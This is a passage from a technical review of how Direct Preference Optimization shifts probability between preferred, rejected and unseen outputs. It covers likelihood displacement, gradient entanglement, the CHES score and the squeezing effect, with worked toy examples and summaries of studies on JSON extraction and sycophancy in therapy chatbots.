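The probability of the preferred output first rises, from 0.111 to a peak of 0.165 at $t \approx 0.83$. It returns to its starting value at $t \approx 1.87$ and keeps falling. The first proposition allows the initial rise because it only requires the upper bound on this probability to fall from the beginning, and that bound starts at 1. The bound guarantees a net loss only once it drops below 0.111, at $t \approx 2.2$. The paper's summary, in which DPO makes preferred outputs "catastrophically plummet", therefore describes only the later part of this run.

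Nothing in the loss stops training when the probability of "ab" peaks. The weighting factor is 0.50 at the start, 0.46 at the peak, and still 0.41 when "ab" has lost everything it gained. By then "cb" is so unlikely that the pair looks like a complete success.

The logit of b never changes, but the probability of b falls from 0.333 to 0.047 because the logit of a grows and the softmax probabilities must sum to 1. This differs from the edit-distance argument, in which the updates push shared tokens down directly. Either effect could occur without the other.

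Changing the rejected output to "cc", which has no letter in common with "ab", shows the effect of the shared letter. Both a and b then have a count difference of +1, $k$ is zero, and the probability of "ab" climbs steadily towards 0.25. If "aa" is preferred to "cc", the probability of "aa" climbs towards 1. The bound stays at 1 in this second case, so the paper is slightly wrong to say that the bound falls strictly whenever the counts of more than one token differ. The preferred output must also contain a token whose count difference is below the maximum.

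Near-identical outputs do more harm when they are longer. If two outputs of 20 tokens differ by one substitution, and the new token occurs only once in the preferred output, then $k=-19$. When the margin reaches 2, the preferred output is about seven times as likely as the rejected one, but the new token repeated 20 times is about 180 million times as likely as the preferred output. Two outputs with no tokens in common, each with 20 different tokens, would have $k=0$. The paper concludes from this contrast that a developer who stops training early enough to protect the near-identical pairs may leave the more distinct ones underfitted.

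### What context changes

The bag-of-words model can't represent "first a, then b", so it gives "ab" and "ba" the same probability. Making "a" more likely in the first position makes it equally more likely in the second, which is why the model produces "aa".

Suppose instead that a model has separate logits for the first letter, the letter after "a" and the letter after "c". DPO would then raise "a" relative to "c" in the first position, raise "b" after "a" and lower "b" after "c". The probability of "ab" would rise at every step towards 1, and that of "aa" would end near zero. The data and loss are unchanged, so the result reverses only because the contexts no longer share logits.

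A transformer uses the same weights in every context but computes separate logits for each, so it can learn that b follows a. An update in one context still changes its predictions in others, especially when its internal states in the two contexts are similar. The bag-of-words result is best read as the extreme case, in which all contexts share the same logits. It shows that DPO can displace a preferred output and favour repetition, but not that a given model will do either.

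Overlapping text is one way for the probabilities of two outputs to move together, but displacement can happen without it. It happened in the Persona runs, where each answer was a single token and the two answers had no tokens in common.

### Records that differ in one label

Some tasks naturally produce near-identical pairs. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract information as JSON from messages between patients and clinicians (the PV-Miner dataset) and from scientific text (SciERC). JSON stores data in named fields between braces and brackets, so two records for the same text share nearly all their punctuation and field names even when one is wrong.

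The preferred output was the correct record, and the rejected output was a valid record with a small, realistic error. For 60% of the pairs, the researchers ran the SFT model on held-out texts and counted which labels it confused. They used those confusions to choose the errors, then replaced a label, deleted a record, added a false one or changed a link between records. The other 40% came from ambiguities that experts had noted while annotating.

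Fodeh and colleagues describe two faults of DPO on such pairs. In "gradient dilution", the update spreads over braces, commas and field names even though only a few tokens determine whether the record is right. In "preferred-token erosion", the margin between the whole outputs widens while low-confidence correct tokens, such as rare labels, become less likely. Their remedy adds an SFT-style term for those tokens.

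Tokens before the first difference between the two outputs cancel out of the gradient, which limits dilution. Changing a label in the last of ten entries therefore spreads the update over little text. Deleting the first entry causes more dilution, because every later entry then follows different text in the two outputs and so does not cancel.

To test for dilution, the researchers sorted tokens into those that determine whether the output is correct, JSON punctuation, and other formatting such as repeated field names. A noticeable share of the gradient in DPO and its variants went to the last two groups. The evidence for erosion is weaker. The diagnostics measure how often the added term switches on, where the gradient goes and how the margin develops, but not the probability of preferred tokens under plain DPO.

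The trained models' scores are less alarming than the diagnosis. The table shows how much each model's F1 score changed between SFT and plain DPO, averaged over three runs. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Coreference means recognising that two expressions refer to the same thing.

| Model | PV-Miner, main labels | PV-Miner, sub-labels | SciERC, relations | SciERC, coreference |
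|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.32 | +1.04 | +0.91 | +3.84 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +0.25 | +1.35 | +0.51 | +0.40 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −0.29 | −0.36 | +1.20 | +1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −5.10 | −1.55 | +2.65 | +2.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.70 | −1.87 | −0.19 | +0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +3.37 | +3.77 | −1.33 | +1.07 |

DPO improved 15 of these 24 scores and lowered nine, with the largest loss in the smallest model. Training on near-identical pairs did not generally ruin the output. Displacement could still have occurred, because a label whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 is still the model's most likely answer, so the score doesn't change.

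### Replies that do not stop

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) report damage to the output itself in *TD-DPO*, a study of much shorter texts. They worked on Chinese-language models that play the therapist in exercises for autistic children. The models tended to be sycophantic, meaning they agreed with a child's false statement or followed the child off the subject.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 replace the child's last line in real dialogues with a factual error or an evasion. A model already fine-tuned on therapy dialogues then replied. If the reply was sycophantic, it became the rejected output, and GPT-4.1 wrote a preferred version with as few changes as possible. Otherwise, the reply became the preferred output, and GPT-4.1 wrote a sycophantic version. An expert then removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

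These pairs were less alike than one would expect from the method. Their average similarity in the training set, calculated from edit distance, was 37%. The preferred replies were only about 16 characters long and the rejected ones about 13, so changing a few characters lowered the similarity considerably.

DPO made the model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less sycophantic, as intended, but its replies also became longer and more repetitive. The share of test replies that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy rose from 58% after SFT to 87% after DPO. Average reply length grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the share of replies with 30 tokens or more rose from 2.2% to 10.4%. The repetition rate, the proportion of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same reply, rose from 0.98% to 4.13%. In one example, the model correctly declined to agree that excavators have wings, then repeatedly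 asked what type of machine it was.

The harm extended beyond provocations like this to ordinary therapy dialogues, where the repetition rate rose from 0.58% to 4.34%. Good reference replies that were not in the preference data also became less likely, with their average negative log-likelihood rising from 2.25 to 2.71.

To find the cause, Lai and colleagues first gave each model a complete reference reply and measured the probability of the end marker at the point where the reply should stop. DPO had lowered it substantially. When they let the models continue for 16 more tokens, the end marker's median probability under DPO stayed below its level after SFT, and more replies never reached a clear signal to stop. They then measured how far the log-probability of each token in the reference replies had moved since SFT. DPO and the researchers' own method, which gives shared tokens less weight,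 had moved the log-probabilities of edited tokens by similar amounts, but DPO had moved those of shared tokens further.

The edit-distance argument may explain the weaker stopping signal. Both outputs in a complete pair finish with the end marker, so they share that token even when they have nothing else in common, and it always comes after the first difference. A model that has just finished SFT should already give the end marker a high probability at the end of a good reply, so the upward push from the chosen reply is weak, and the downward push from the rejected reply can outweigh it.

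To test the role of shared tokens more directly, the researchers varied the weight of these tokens in the loss, separately for the two outputs of each pair, and measured the replies to the sycophancy test.

| Training | Weight of shared tokens in preferred output | Weight in rejected output | Mean reply length (tokens) | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 9.54 | 0.98% |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 17.76 | 4.13% |
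| Preferred side reweighted | 0.5 | 1 | 17.16 | 5.28% |
| Both sides reweighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.00 | 1.41% |
| Shared tokens removed | 0 | 0 | 9.32 | 0.45% |
| Rejected side reweighted (TD-DPO) | 1 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 0.33% |

Weakening only the upward push on shared tokens made repetition worse than under DPO, while weakening only the downward push nearly eliminated it. Removing shared tokens from the loss also brought length and repetition back to about their SFT levels or below. These results would be expected if the downward push on shared tokens causes the damage. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the shared tokens, because in the runs with a weight of 0.5 the edited tokens on the same side also counted double.

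The same study also tested SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides each output's log-probability by its length and uses no reference model. With the same pairs and every shared token kept in the loss, it produced replies of 7.9 tokens with a repetition rate of 0.36%. Shared tokens therefore do not cause degeneration under every preference loss. Because SimPO corrects for length, its success also suggests another explanation for the longer replies. The preferred outputs were longer than the rejected ones, so plain DPO may have learned to prefer length.

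The researchers also built a second training set without asking GPT-4.1 for minimal changes, and average similarity fell to 22%. If overlap were the main problem, DPO should have done less harm with this set. Instead, the model's replies were slightly longer, at 19.2 tokens, and slightly more repetitive, at 4.57%. This is a weak test because neither set contained many near-identical pairs and the second had longer outputs, but it doesn't support the idea that more overlap always means more damage.

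### The most common words

In ordinary chat data, two answers to the same question rarely differ by only one word, but they still share many tokens, mainly the most common ones in the language. Saini and colleagues counted these tokens in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. With the Qwen tokenizer, 69 token types made up 55.1% of the text in the answers and 85.9% of the overlap within pairs. In a second dataset, based on UltraFeedback, 50 to 53 types made up 47% to 52% of the overlap, depending on the tokenizer. The types were mostly words such as "the" and "and", punctuation, digits and formatting, but all three lists also included the end marker.

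The bag-of-words model describes this kind of overlap, since a token counts as shared wherever it occurs in the two answers. The overlap doesn't measure whether the contexts are alike, so it doesn't directly show whether the two pushes cancel.

Common tokens carry little information about which answer people prefer. Saini and colleagues used PairRM, a model that compares answers, to rank pairs from HH-RLHF, both complete and with some tokens deleted. PairRM agreed with the human label 67.8% of the time on complete answers, but only 51.7% of the time, close to chance, on the common tokens alone. Agreement was 61.4% with the common tokens deleted, compared with 56.7% when the same number of tokens were deleted at random.

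They then tested whether these tokens couple the two outputs during training. At several points in a DPO run, they computed the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Leaving out the terms for common tokens lowered the average cosine at every point measured. Common tokens therefore contribute to the coupling, but the cosine alone doesn't determine whether the preferred output's probability falls, because that also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Saini and colleagues present the measurement as a diagnostic and do not claim that masking removes entanglement in general.

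Their method drops the common tokens from the DPO score but leaves them in the text the model reads. With about 50 token types masked, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges answers, rose from 50.4% under DPO to 53.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 49.7% to 52.8%. Masking 50 random, rare or moderately common types instead brought no gain.

The benefit depended heavily on the number of masked token types. In the Llama model, masking about 25 gave a win rate of 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO. If common tokens were only noise, masking half of them should have helped a little. Win rate measures answer quality, not the probability of preferred outputs, so these results do not show that masking prevents displacement.

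## How similar internal representations tie the two outputs together

With a free logit for every token, as in the earlier three-outcome example, DPO always raises the preferred token in a pair of one-token outputs. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of the two tokens, a small step changes the preferred log-probability in proportion to

$$1-p^++p^-.$$

The term $1-p^+$ comes from the rise in the preferred token's logit, and $p^-$ comes from the fall in the rejected token's logit, which raises the probability of every other token. Their sum is never negative.

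Razin and colleagues prove that if DPO trains only the model's last layer on a single pair of one-token outputs, the preferred token never loses probability. Yet preferred tokens did lose probability in the Persona runs, which also used one prompt and one token per output. This suggests that the drop comes from training parameters before the last layer, where a single change affects every token at once.

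### One hidden state for all tokens

A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden state. Its last layer holds an unembedding vector $w_z$ for each token $z$. The logit of $z$ is the inner product $w_z\cdot h$, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

Every token's logit depends on the same $h$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $w^+-w^-$, because this widens the gap between the preferred and rejected logits fastest. The preferred token's own logit then changes in proportion to $w^+\cdot(w^+-w^-)$. If the rejected token's vector $w^-$ points roughly the same way as the preferred token's vector $w^+$ and is longer, this product is negative and the preferred logit falls.

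In an invented model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors, "Never" is a stronger version of "No" and "Yes" points the opposite way. The hidden state is $(0,-1)$. The table shows the result of one gradient step of size 0.05 on the margin, applied to both the hidden state and the unembedding vectors.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
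| "No" (preferred) | (2, 0) | 0.468 | 0.401 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (4, 2) | 0.063 | 0.033 |
| "Yes" | (−2, 0) | 0.468 | 0.566 |

"No" was about 7 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 12 times as likely, so the loss has fallen. But the model is now more likely to answer "Yes".

Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues gives the rate of change for any model of this two-stage form. It can be written compactly as

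$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p^+\;\propto\;(1-p^++p^-)\,\|h\|^2+(w^+-\bar w)\cdot(w^+-w^-),\qquad \bar w=\sum_z p_z w_z.$$

The first term is the control case again, scaled by the squared length of the hidden state. The second comes from moving the hidden state. Multiplied out, it contains the two quantities that can make the preferred token fall:

$$-(1-p^++p^-)\,w^+\cdot w^-\;-\sum_{z\ne y^+,\,y^-}p_z\,w_z\cdot(w^+-w^-).$$

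The left-hand term lowers the preferred token's probability when its unembedding vector resembles that of the rejected token. The sum lowers it when the tokens that the model already finds likely have unembedding vectors that point in the direction $w^+-w^-$. In the invented model, these two contribute −4.76 and −1.87, and the other terms contribute a combined +3.99, for a total of −2.64.

Theorem 2 covers the tokens outside the pair. Apart from a term that is the same for all of them, the log-probability of token $z$ grows in proportion to $w_z\cdot(w^+-w^-)$. Subtracting $w^-$ can leave a direction only weakly aligned with $w^+$. Razin and colleagues split $w^+-w^-$ into a part along $w^+$ and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part was longer for every model and token pair in their main Persona results. Since unembedding vectors partly encode meaning, tokens with an unrelated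 or opposite meaning can gain probability. This explains how the probability of "Yes" could rise when OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never". The theorem describes only one instant of training, though, and "Yes" soon lost that gain.

The theorems treat the hidden state of every possible text as a separate parameter that training can move freely. This is a strong simplification, because in a real network the same weights produce all the hidden states, so changing one changes others. The theory therefore covers interference between texts through the last layer but not deeper in the network. It also assumes infinitely small training steps, which is a milder simplification because fine-tuning normally uses low learning rates.

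### Outputs of several tokens

A longer output has one hidden state for each position, computed from the prompt and the tokens before that position. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the preferred output, and $h^-_k$ the same for the rejected output. Theorem 3 covers outputs that differ from the first token on. Besides the unembedding terms for the first tokens and a term that is never negative, the rate of change of the preferred log-probability contains

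$$-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\;h^+_k\cdot h^-_{k'}\;+\;\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\;h^+_k\cdot h^+_{k'}.$$

Each coefficient $\alpha$ is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at two positions, and lies between −2 and 2. The error at a position is a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary. Each entry is 1 if that token comes next and 0 otherwise, minus the probability the model gave it. The coefficient is positive when the model makes similar errors at both positions, for instance by underestimating the same token. In that case, similar hidden states across the two outputs lower the preferred output's probability, while similar hidden states within the preferred output raise it.

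This fills a gap in the edit-distance argument, which assumed that a shared token has the same logit in both contexts. Take the earlier example of a shared token with probability 0.95 after the preferred text and 0.80 after the rejected text, and let both hidden states have length 1. The update to the token's unembedding vector then changes its logit in the preferred context in proportion to

$$0.05-0.20\;h^+\cdot h^-.$$

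This is −0.15 when the hidden states are identical, which is the edit-distance result, and +0.05 when they are at right angles, as with separate logits. The sign changes at an inner product of 0.25, so the downward push can win even if the two contexts are not very similar. Training also moves the hidden state in the preferred context, which helps raise the token's probability and can offset some of the decrease.

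### The CHES score

Computing every coefficient in Theorem 3 would be laborious. Across three models and two datasets, Razin and colleagues found that on average more than 69% of the coefficients were positive, and they replaced all of them with 1. The double sums then collapse. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden states of the two outputs, what remains is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

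$$\text{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^--\|H^+\|^2.$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. Replacing the coefficients is crude, since nearly a third of them have the opposite sign or are zero, so experiments need to test whether the score predicts displacement.

The table gives the score for four invented pairs of outputs with two-dimensional hidden states. Every list of hidden states starts with (1, 0) because both outputs start from the same prompt. The last column uses the average hidden state of each output instead of the sum, a variant that Razin and colleagues call length-normalised.

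| Preferred states | Rejected states | $H^+$ | $H^-$ | CHES | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), (0,1) | (1,0), (1,1) | (1,1) | (2,1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1,0), (0,1) | (1,0), (0,−1) | (1,1) | (1,−1) | −2 | −0.5 |
| (1,0), (0,1) | (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) | (1,1) | (2,2) | 2 | 0 |
| (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) | (1,0), (0,1) | (2,2) | (1,1) | −4 | 0 |

The top two rows differ only in the direction of the rejected output's second state, and the more similar pair scores higher. The bottom two rows contain the same two outputs with the preferred and rejected labels swapped. The score is high when the longer output is rejected and very low when it is preferred.

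### Which pairs lower the preferred output

To test the score, Razin and colleagues computed it for every pair in a random sample of 5,000 from UltraFeedback and for the human comparisons in AlpacaFarm, another dataset of chat answers. This takes a single pass of the model over the data, with no training. They then picked subsets of 512 pairs around the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They used DPO to train a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one pass, or 16 updates. They repeated this for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, averaging three runs for each subset.

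In the models tested, ranking the UltraFeedback subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The preferred outputs lost a lot of log-probability in the high-scoring subsets and gained some in the low-scoring ones. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, a preference loss that aims for a fixed margin.

The researchers repeated the procedure with two simpler measures of similarity: edit distance, adjusted for length, and the inner product of the two outputs' final hidden states. Neither picked out the harmful pairs. In almost every subset chosen with these measures, the preferred outputs gained log-probability, and the few losses were minor.

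Length may explain part of the score's success. The rejected output was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, and the preferred output was often longer in low-scoring pairs. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different outputs were positive, so each extra rejected token tends to raise the score. If all hidden states were the same vector of length 1, the score would depend only on the number of tokens in each output. A preferred output of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score $100\times150-100^2=5{,}000$, and swapping the labels would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues did not compare CHES with the plain difference in length, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add.

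Judging by the refusal data, internal representations add some information. Even the length-normalised score tended to be higher when both outputs were refusals or both were non-refusals than when only one was a refusal. Training on the most dissimilar pairs, the 5% with the lowest normalised scores, made the models refuse more often. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* accepts this evidence but objects that dropping high-scoring pairs also discards any useful comparisons they contain.

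### What the edit-distance result leaves standing

The percentile experiment is evidence against using edit distance to find harmful pairs in ordinary chat data. It provides much less evidence about pairs that differ in a single word, because even the most similar tenth of pairs in a chat dataset may include few of them.

CHES would also not rank pairs of nearly identical outputs at the top, because $H^-$ is usually close to $H^+$ for these pairs. Their score is then close to zero, far below that of a pair with a much longer rejected output. The gradients of the two outputs also nearly cancel, so 16 updates may be too few to change their probabilities much. Edit distance is the same whether the differing word comes first or last, although only the tokens after that word can receive conflicting updates.

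A smaller experiment isolates that effect of position. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets as "Positive" or "Negative". The preferred output gave the right label and the rejected output gave the wrong one. The datasets differed only in the wording around the label. One used the label alone, another added "sentiment" after it, and a third added "sentiment based on my judgement".

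The preferred log-probability rose only when the output was the label alone. It fell when a shared word followed the label, and fell further with the longer ending. In outputs with shared text on both sides of the label, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical tokens pointed in similar directions, some almost exactly. So training on near-identical pairs can lower the preferred log-probability, as the edit-distance argument predicts, at least in a small model with a very regular task.

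Yuan and colleagues also derive this effect of position mathematically, for a model with free logits and under the *Smaug* assumption about shared tokens. (Their formula for the differing token has the signs of $p^+$ and $p^-$ reversed, evidently a slip, which does not affect the conclusion.)

### Gradient entanglement

The hidden-state theorems describe one simplified architecture, but the earlier condition on the gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$ of the two log-probabilities applies to any: the preferred output falls when $g^+\cdot g^-$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues, who named this coupling gradient entanglement, add that the rejected log-probability changes in proportion to $g^+\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2$. Both log-probabilities therefore fall when the inner product lies between the two squared lengths and the rejected gradient is the longer one:

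$$\|g^+\|^2<g^+\cdot g^-<\|g^-\|^2.$$

If the preferred output's gradient is longer than the rejected output's, and their inner product falls between the two squared lengths, both outputs become more likely. The CHES score, $-H^+\cdot(H^+-H^-)$, has the same form as the change in the preferred output's log-probability, but with the sign reversed and summed hidden states in place of gradients.

Dividing by the gradients' lengths shows that the preferred output's probability falls only if the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$. Since a cosine is at most 1, a small step on one pair can lower that probability only if the rejected gradient is longer than the preferred one.

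| Length of $g^+$ | Length of $g^-$ | Cosine | Preferred change | Rejected change | Margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −3.4 | +3.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 | +2.6 |

Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected gradient was often larger than the preferred one. One plausible reason is that SFT on the preferred outputs trains the model to predict them well, and tokens with larger prediction errors tend to have larger gradients. Another is that a longer output's gradient is a sum over more tokens, which fits the long rejected outputs among the pairs with high CHES scores.

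However, the condition did not correctly predict whether the preferred log-probability would rise or fall in the sentiment experiment. When shared words followed the label, it fell even though the inner product stayed below $\|g^+\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their approximation, which assumes a very small step, was too loose. The dataset may also have contributed, because the same sentence was the preferred output for some tweets and the rejected output for others, and the condition covers only one pair at a time.

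### When a single step raises or lowers an output

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the condition during a training run of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The preferred log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected one fell throughout. The quantity $\|g^+\|^2-g^+\cdot g^-$ started positive and turned negative, consistent with the rise and fall. The Persona runs also showed an early rise followed by a drop. A likely reason is that the preferred output's gradient shrinks as that output becomes more likely during training, while the rejected output's gradient grows as that output becomes less likely.

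Jian and colleagues also state that whenever the preferred output loses probability, the rejected one must lose more. This is true of log-probabilities but not necessarily of probabilities. In the invented model above, the preferred "No" lost 0.067, while the rejected "Never" lost only 0.031. A rejected output that starts out unlikely has little probability to lose, so most of the probability that moves to other outputs can come from the preferred one.

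DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, and other losses do not. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, study any loss that depends on the two log-probabilities, including losses that score each output separately. Every such loss produces an update of the form $d^+g^+-d^-g^-$, where the loss determines only the two weights. If the weights and the cosine $\rho$ are positive, the preferred output does not fall and the rejected output does not rise as long as

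$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}\;\le\;\frac{d^+}{d^-}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}.$$

In the middle row of the last table, the ratio of weights would have to lie between 1.2 and 3.3. DPO's ratio is always 1, so the probability of the preferred output falls. Chen and colleagues offer this range as a test of which way each output's probability moves at a given moment, not as a prediction of a whole training run.

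The coupling also occurs in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a question, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct answers often lost probability or barely gained any, and calls this lazy likelihood displacement. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives a version of Theorem 3 for GRPO, with sums over all the sampled answers instead of one pair. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends it to models that call outside tools between steps. In this setting, wrong answers lower the probability of correct ones most when their hidden states are similar and when the model already assigns the wrong answers low probability, because unlikely tokens produce larger errors.

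### Interference from other pairs

Kim and colleagues derive a rule for whole outputs that at first seems to exclude displacement. One DPO step raises an output's probability if the output wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the current model implies, and lowers it if the share is smaller. For example, if an output wins 60% of its comparisons and the model implies 70%, its probability should fall. An output that appears in only one pair, as the preferred one, wins 100% of its comparisons. The model always implies less than 100%, so under this rule the output's probability must rise.

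The formula behind this rule is the free-logit case with whole outputs in place of tokens. It has no term for the influence of one output on another, so it agreed with Kim and colleagues' experiment on a single pair but failed when they trained on a batch.

Razin and colleagues calculate the missing influence for one-token outputs. Suppose that another pair in the data has a different prompt, with preferred token $a$ and rejected token $b$. Its effect on the preferred token $y^+$ of the first prompt is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states times

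$$\mathbb{1}[y^+=a]-\mathbb{1}[y^+=b]+p_b-p_a,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities of the two tokens after the first prompt. In the Persona data, all the inner products between prompts were positive for all three models.

The other pair therefore pushes $y^+$ down if $y^+$ is its rejected token, which amounts to contradictory training data. But it can also push $y^+$ down when the pairs have no token in common. Suppose the first prompt's preferred token is "No", and the other pair prefers "Sure" over "Maybe". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.20 and "Maybe" 0.05 after the first prompt, the factor is −0.15. "No" then loses probability after the first prompt and "Sure" gains it, even though the preference data for that prompt doesn't include "Sure".

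## Where the lost probability goes and how output degenerates

When both outputs of a pair lose probability, other outputs gain it. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that pushing down an unlikely token can move probability to the token that was already most likely, and that some of this probability comes from tokens nobody rejected. They named this the squeezing effect.

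### One step against an unlikely token

Suppose that training takes a downward step of size $\eta$ on the log-probability of token $y$ at one position. By the softmax rates given earlier, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\quad(i\ne y).$$

Every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's probability. The table shows the effect of a step of size 1 that pushes down the least likely of four tokens.

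| Token | Probability before | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.810 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.140 |
| C | 0.07 | +0.07 | 0.043 |
| D (rejected) | 0.03 | −0.97 | 0.007 |

The logits of B and C rise, but A's rises so much more that both tokens lose probability. A gains 0.110 in probability, of which 0.023 comes from D and the rest, nearly four-fifths, comes from B and C.

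For a very small step, a token other than $y$ gains probability only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y.$$

In the example the threshold is 0.506, so only A gains probability. The threshold is high when a few tokens hold most of the probability, because the sum of squares is then large, and when the rejected token is unlikely, because its probability is subtracted from that sum. If all tokens are equally likely, the threshold is zero and the other tokens share the released probability equally. If the step pushes down A instead of D, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. A step of size 1 then changes the probabilities of A to D to 0.597, 0.281, 0.086 and 0.036.

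For logistic regression, which corresponds to a network that trains only its last layer, Ren and Sutherland proved that the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They argued for the rest of the pattern as general trends and illustrated them in a simulation with 50 classes. When the probabilities were nearly flat, a step that pushed down one class spread its probability evenly. When classes 5 to 11 held most of the probability, pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. But pushing down class 42, whose probability was about 0.00001, raised class 11 and lowered all the others. The trend was clearer with 1,000 classes, though Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effective step may have been larger.

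A token with a probability of 0.00001 has almost no probability left to lose, yet its logit falls by nearly the full step. DPO's weighting factor doesn't prevent this, because it starts at 0.5 for every pair, however unlikely the rejected output already is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, traces the squeezing effect to such "easy negatives" and finds that the factor often doesn't shrink their gradient enough.

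### Why the two outputs need different contexts

When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same context, DPO's upward step for the preferred token cancels the downward step's effect on the logits of all other tokens, as with "12" and "15" in the earlier example. Squeezing in DPO therefore comes from positions after the two outputs first differ. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but analyse only the downward step, leaving the interaction of the two steps to later work.

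A step taken after the rejected text reaches other contexts through the weights they share. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of training in context $u$ on the log-probabilities in context $o$ as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid o)\approx-\eta\,A(o)\,K(o,u)\,G(u).$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context. $K$ measures how strongly a weight change that moves the logits in one context also moves those in the other, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. DPO adds one such product for the preferred output and one for the rejected output. The more the two values of $K$ differ, the less the two steps cancel.

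### Tracking the probability in language models

To look for the effect, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of both outputs in the pair and of many others, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the pair, answers to other prompts and random English sentences.

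Under DPO, all the tracked outputs became less likely, so the lost probability did not go to any of them. Rephrasings of the preferred output lost probability faster than the preferred output itself, which DPO directly pushed up, but more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected output.

The researchers then recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred output. In the run they describe in most detail, the sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred outputs themselves from −130 to −90. The model had come to assign much more probability to its top token at each position, whether or not that token matched the preferred output.

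Longer SFT before DPO made the other outputs fall faster. This is consistent with the squeezing effect, because SFT on preferred outputs concentrates probability and leaves the rejected ones less likely. It is also consistent with the KL argument in *From r to Q*, because outputs that a model already fits well have more probability to lose.

More specific evidence comes from including the rejected outputs in SFT along with the preferred ones, so that DPO no longer started by pushing down unlikely text. The probability of the other outputs then fell more slowly, and the most likely tokens ended with a lower log-probability than in the standard run.

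Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration makes repeated phrases easier to sample, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links it to a "repeater phenomenon". Both kinds of model in the SFT comparison produced some degenerate answers. Ren and Sutherland report fewer with the extended SFT data but give no count, so their evidence is much stronger for the concentration than for the repetition.

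### Outputs that never appear in the data

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe probability moving instead to outputs outside the preference data. They call this dispersion, and the other two Ds are a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected outputs and a degradation of DPO into merely suppressing them.

Their theory relies on the loss being more sensitive to the less likely output. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the derivative with respect to it grows without limit if $\beta$ is below 1, while the derivative with respect to the preferred probability approaches zero. But the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size and opposite in sign. An appendix to *3D-Properties* likewise finds that the gradients on individual token logits are of similar size for the two outputs. The exploding derivative alone therefore does not explain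 dispersion.

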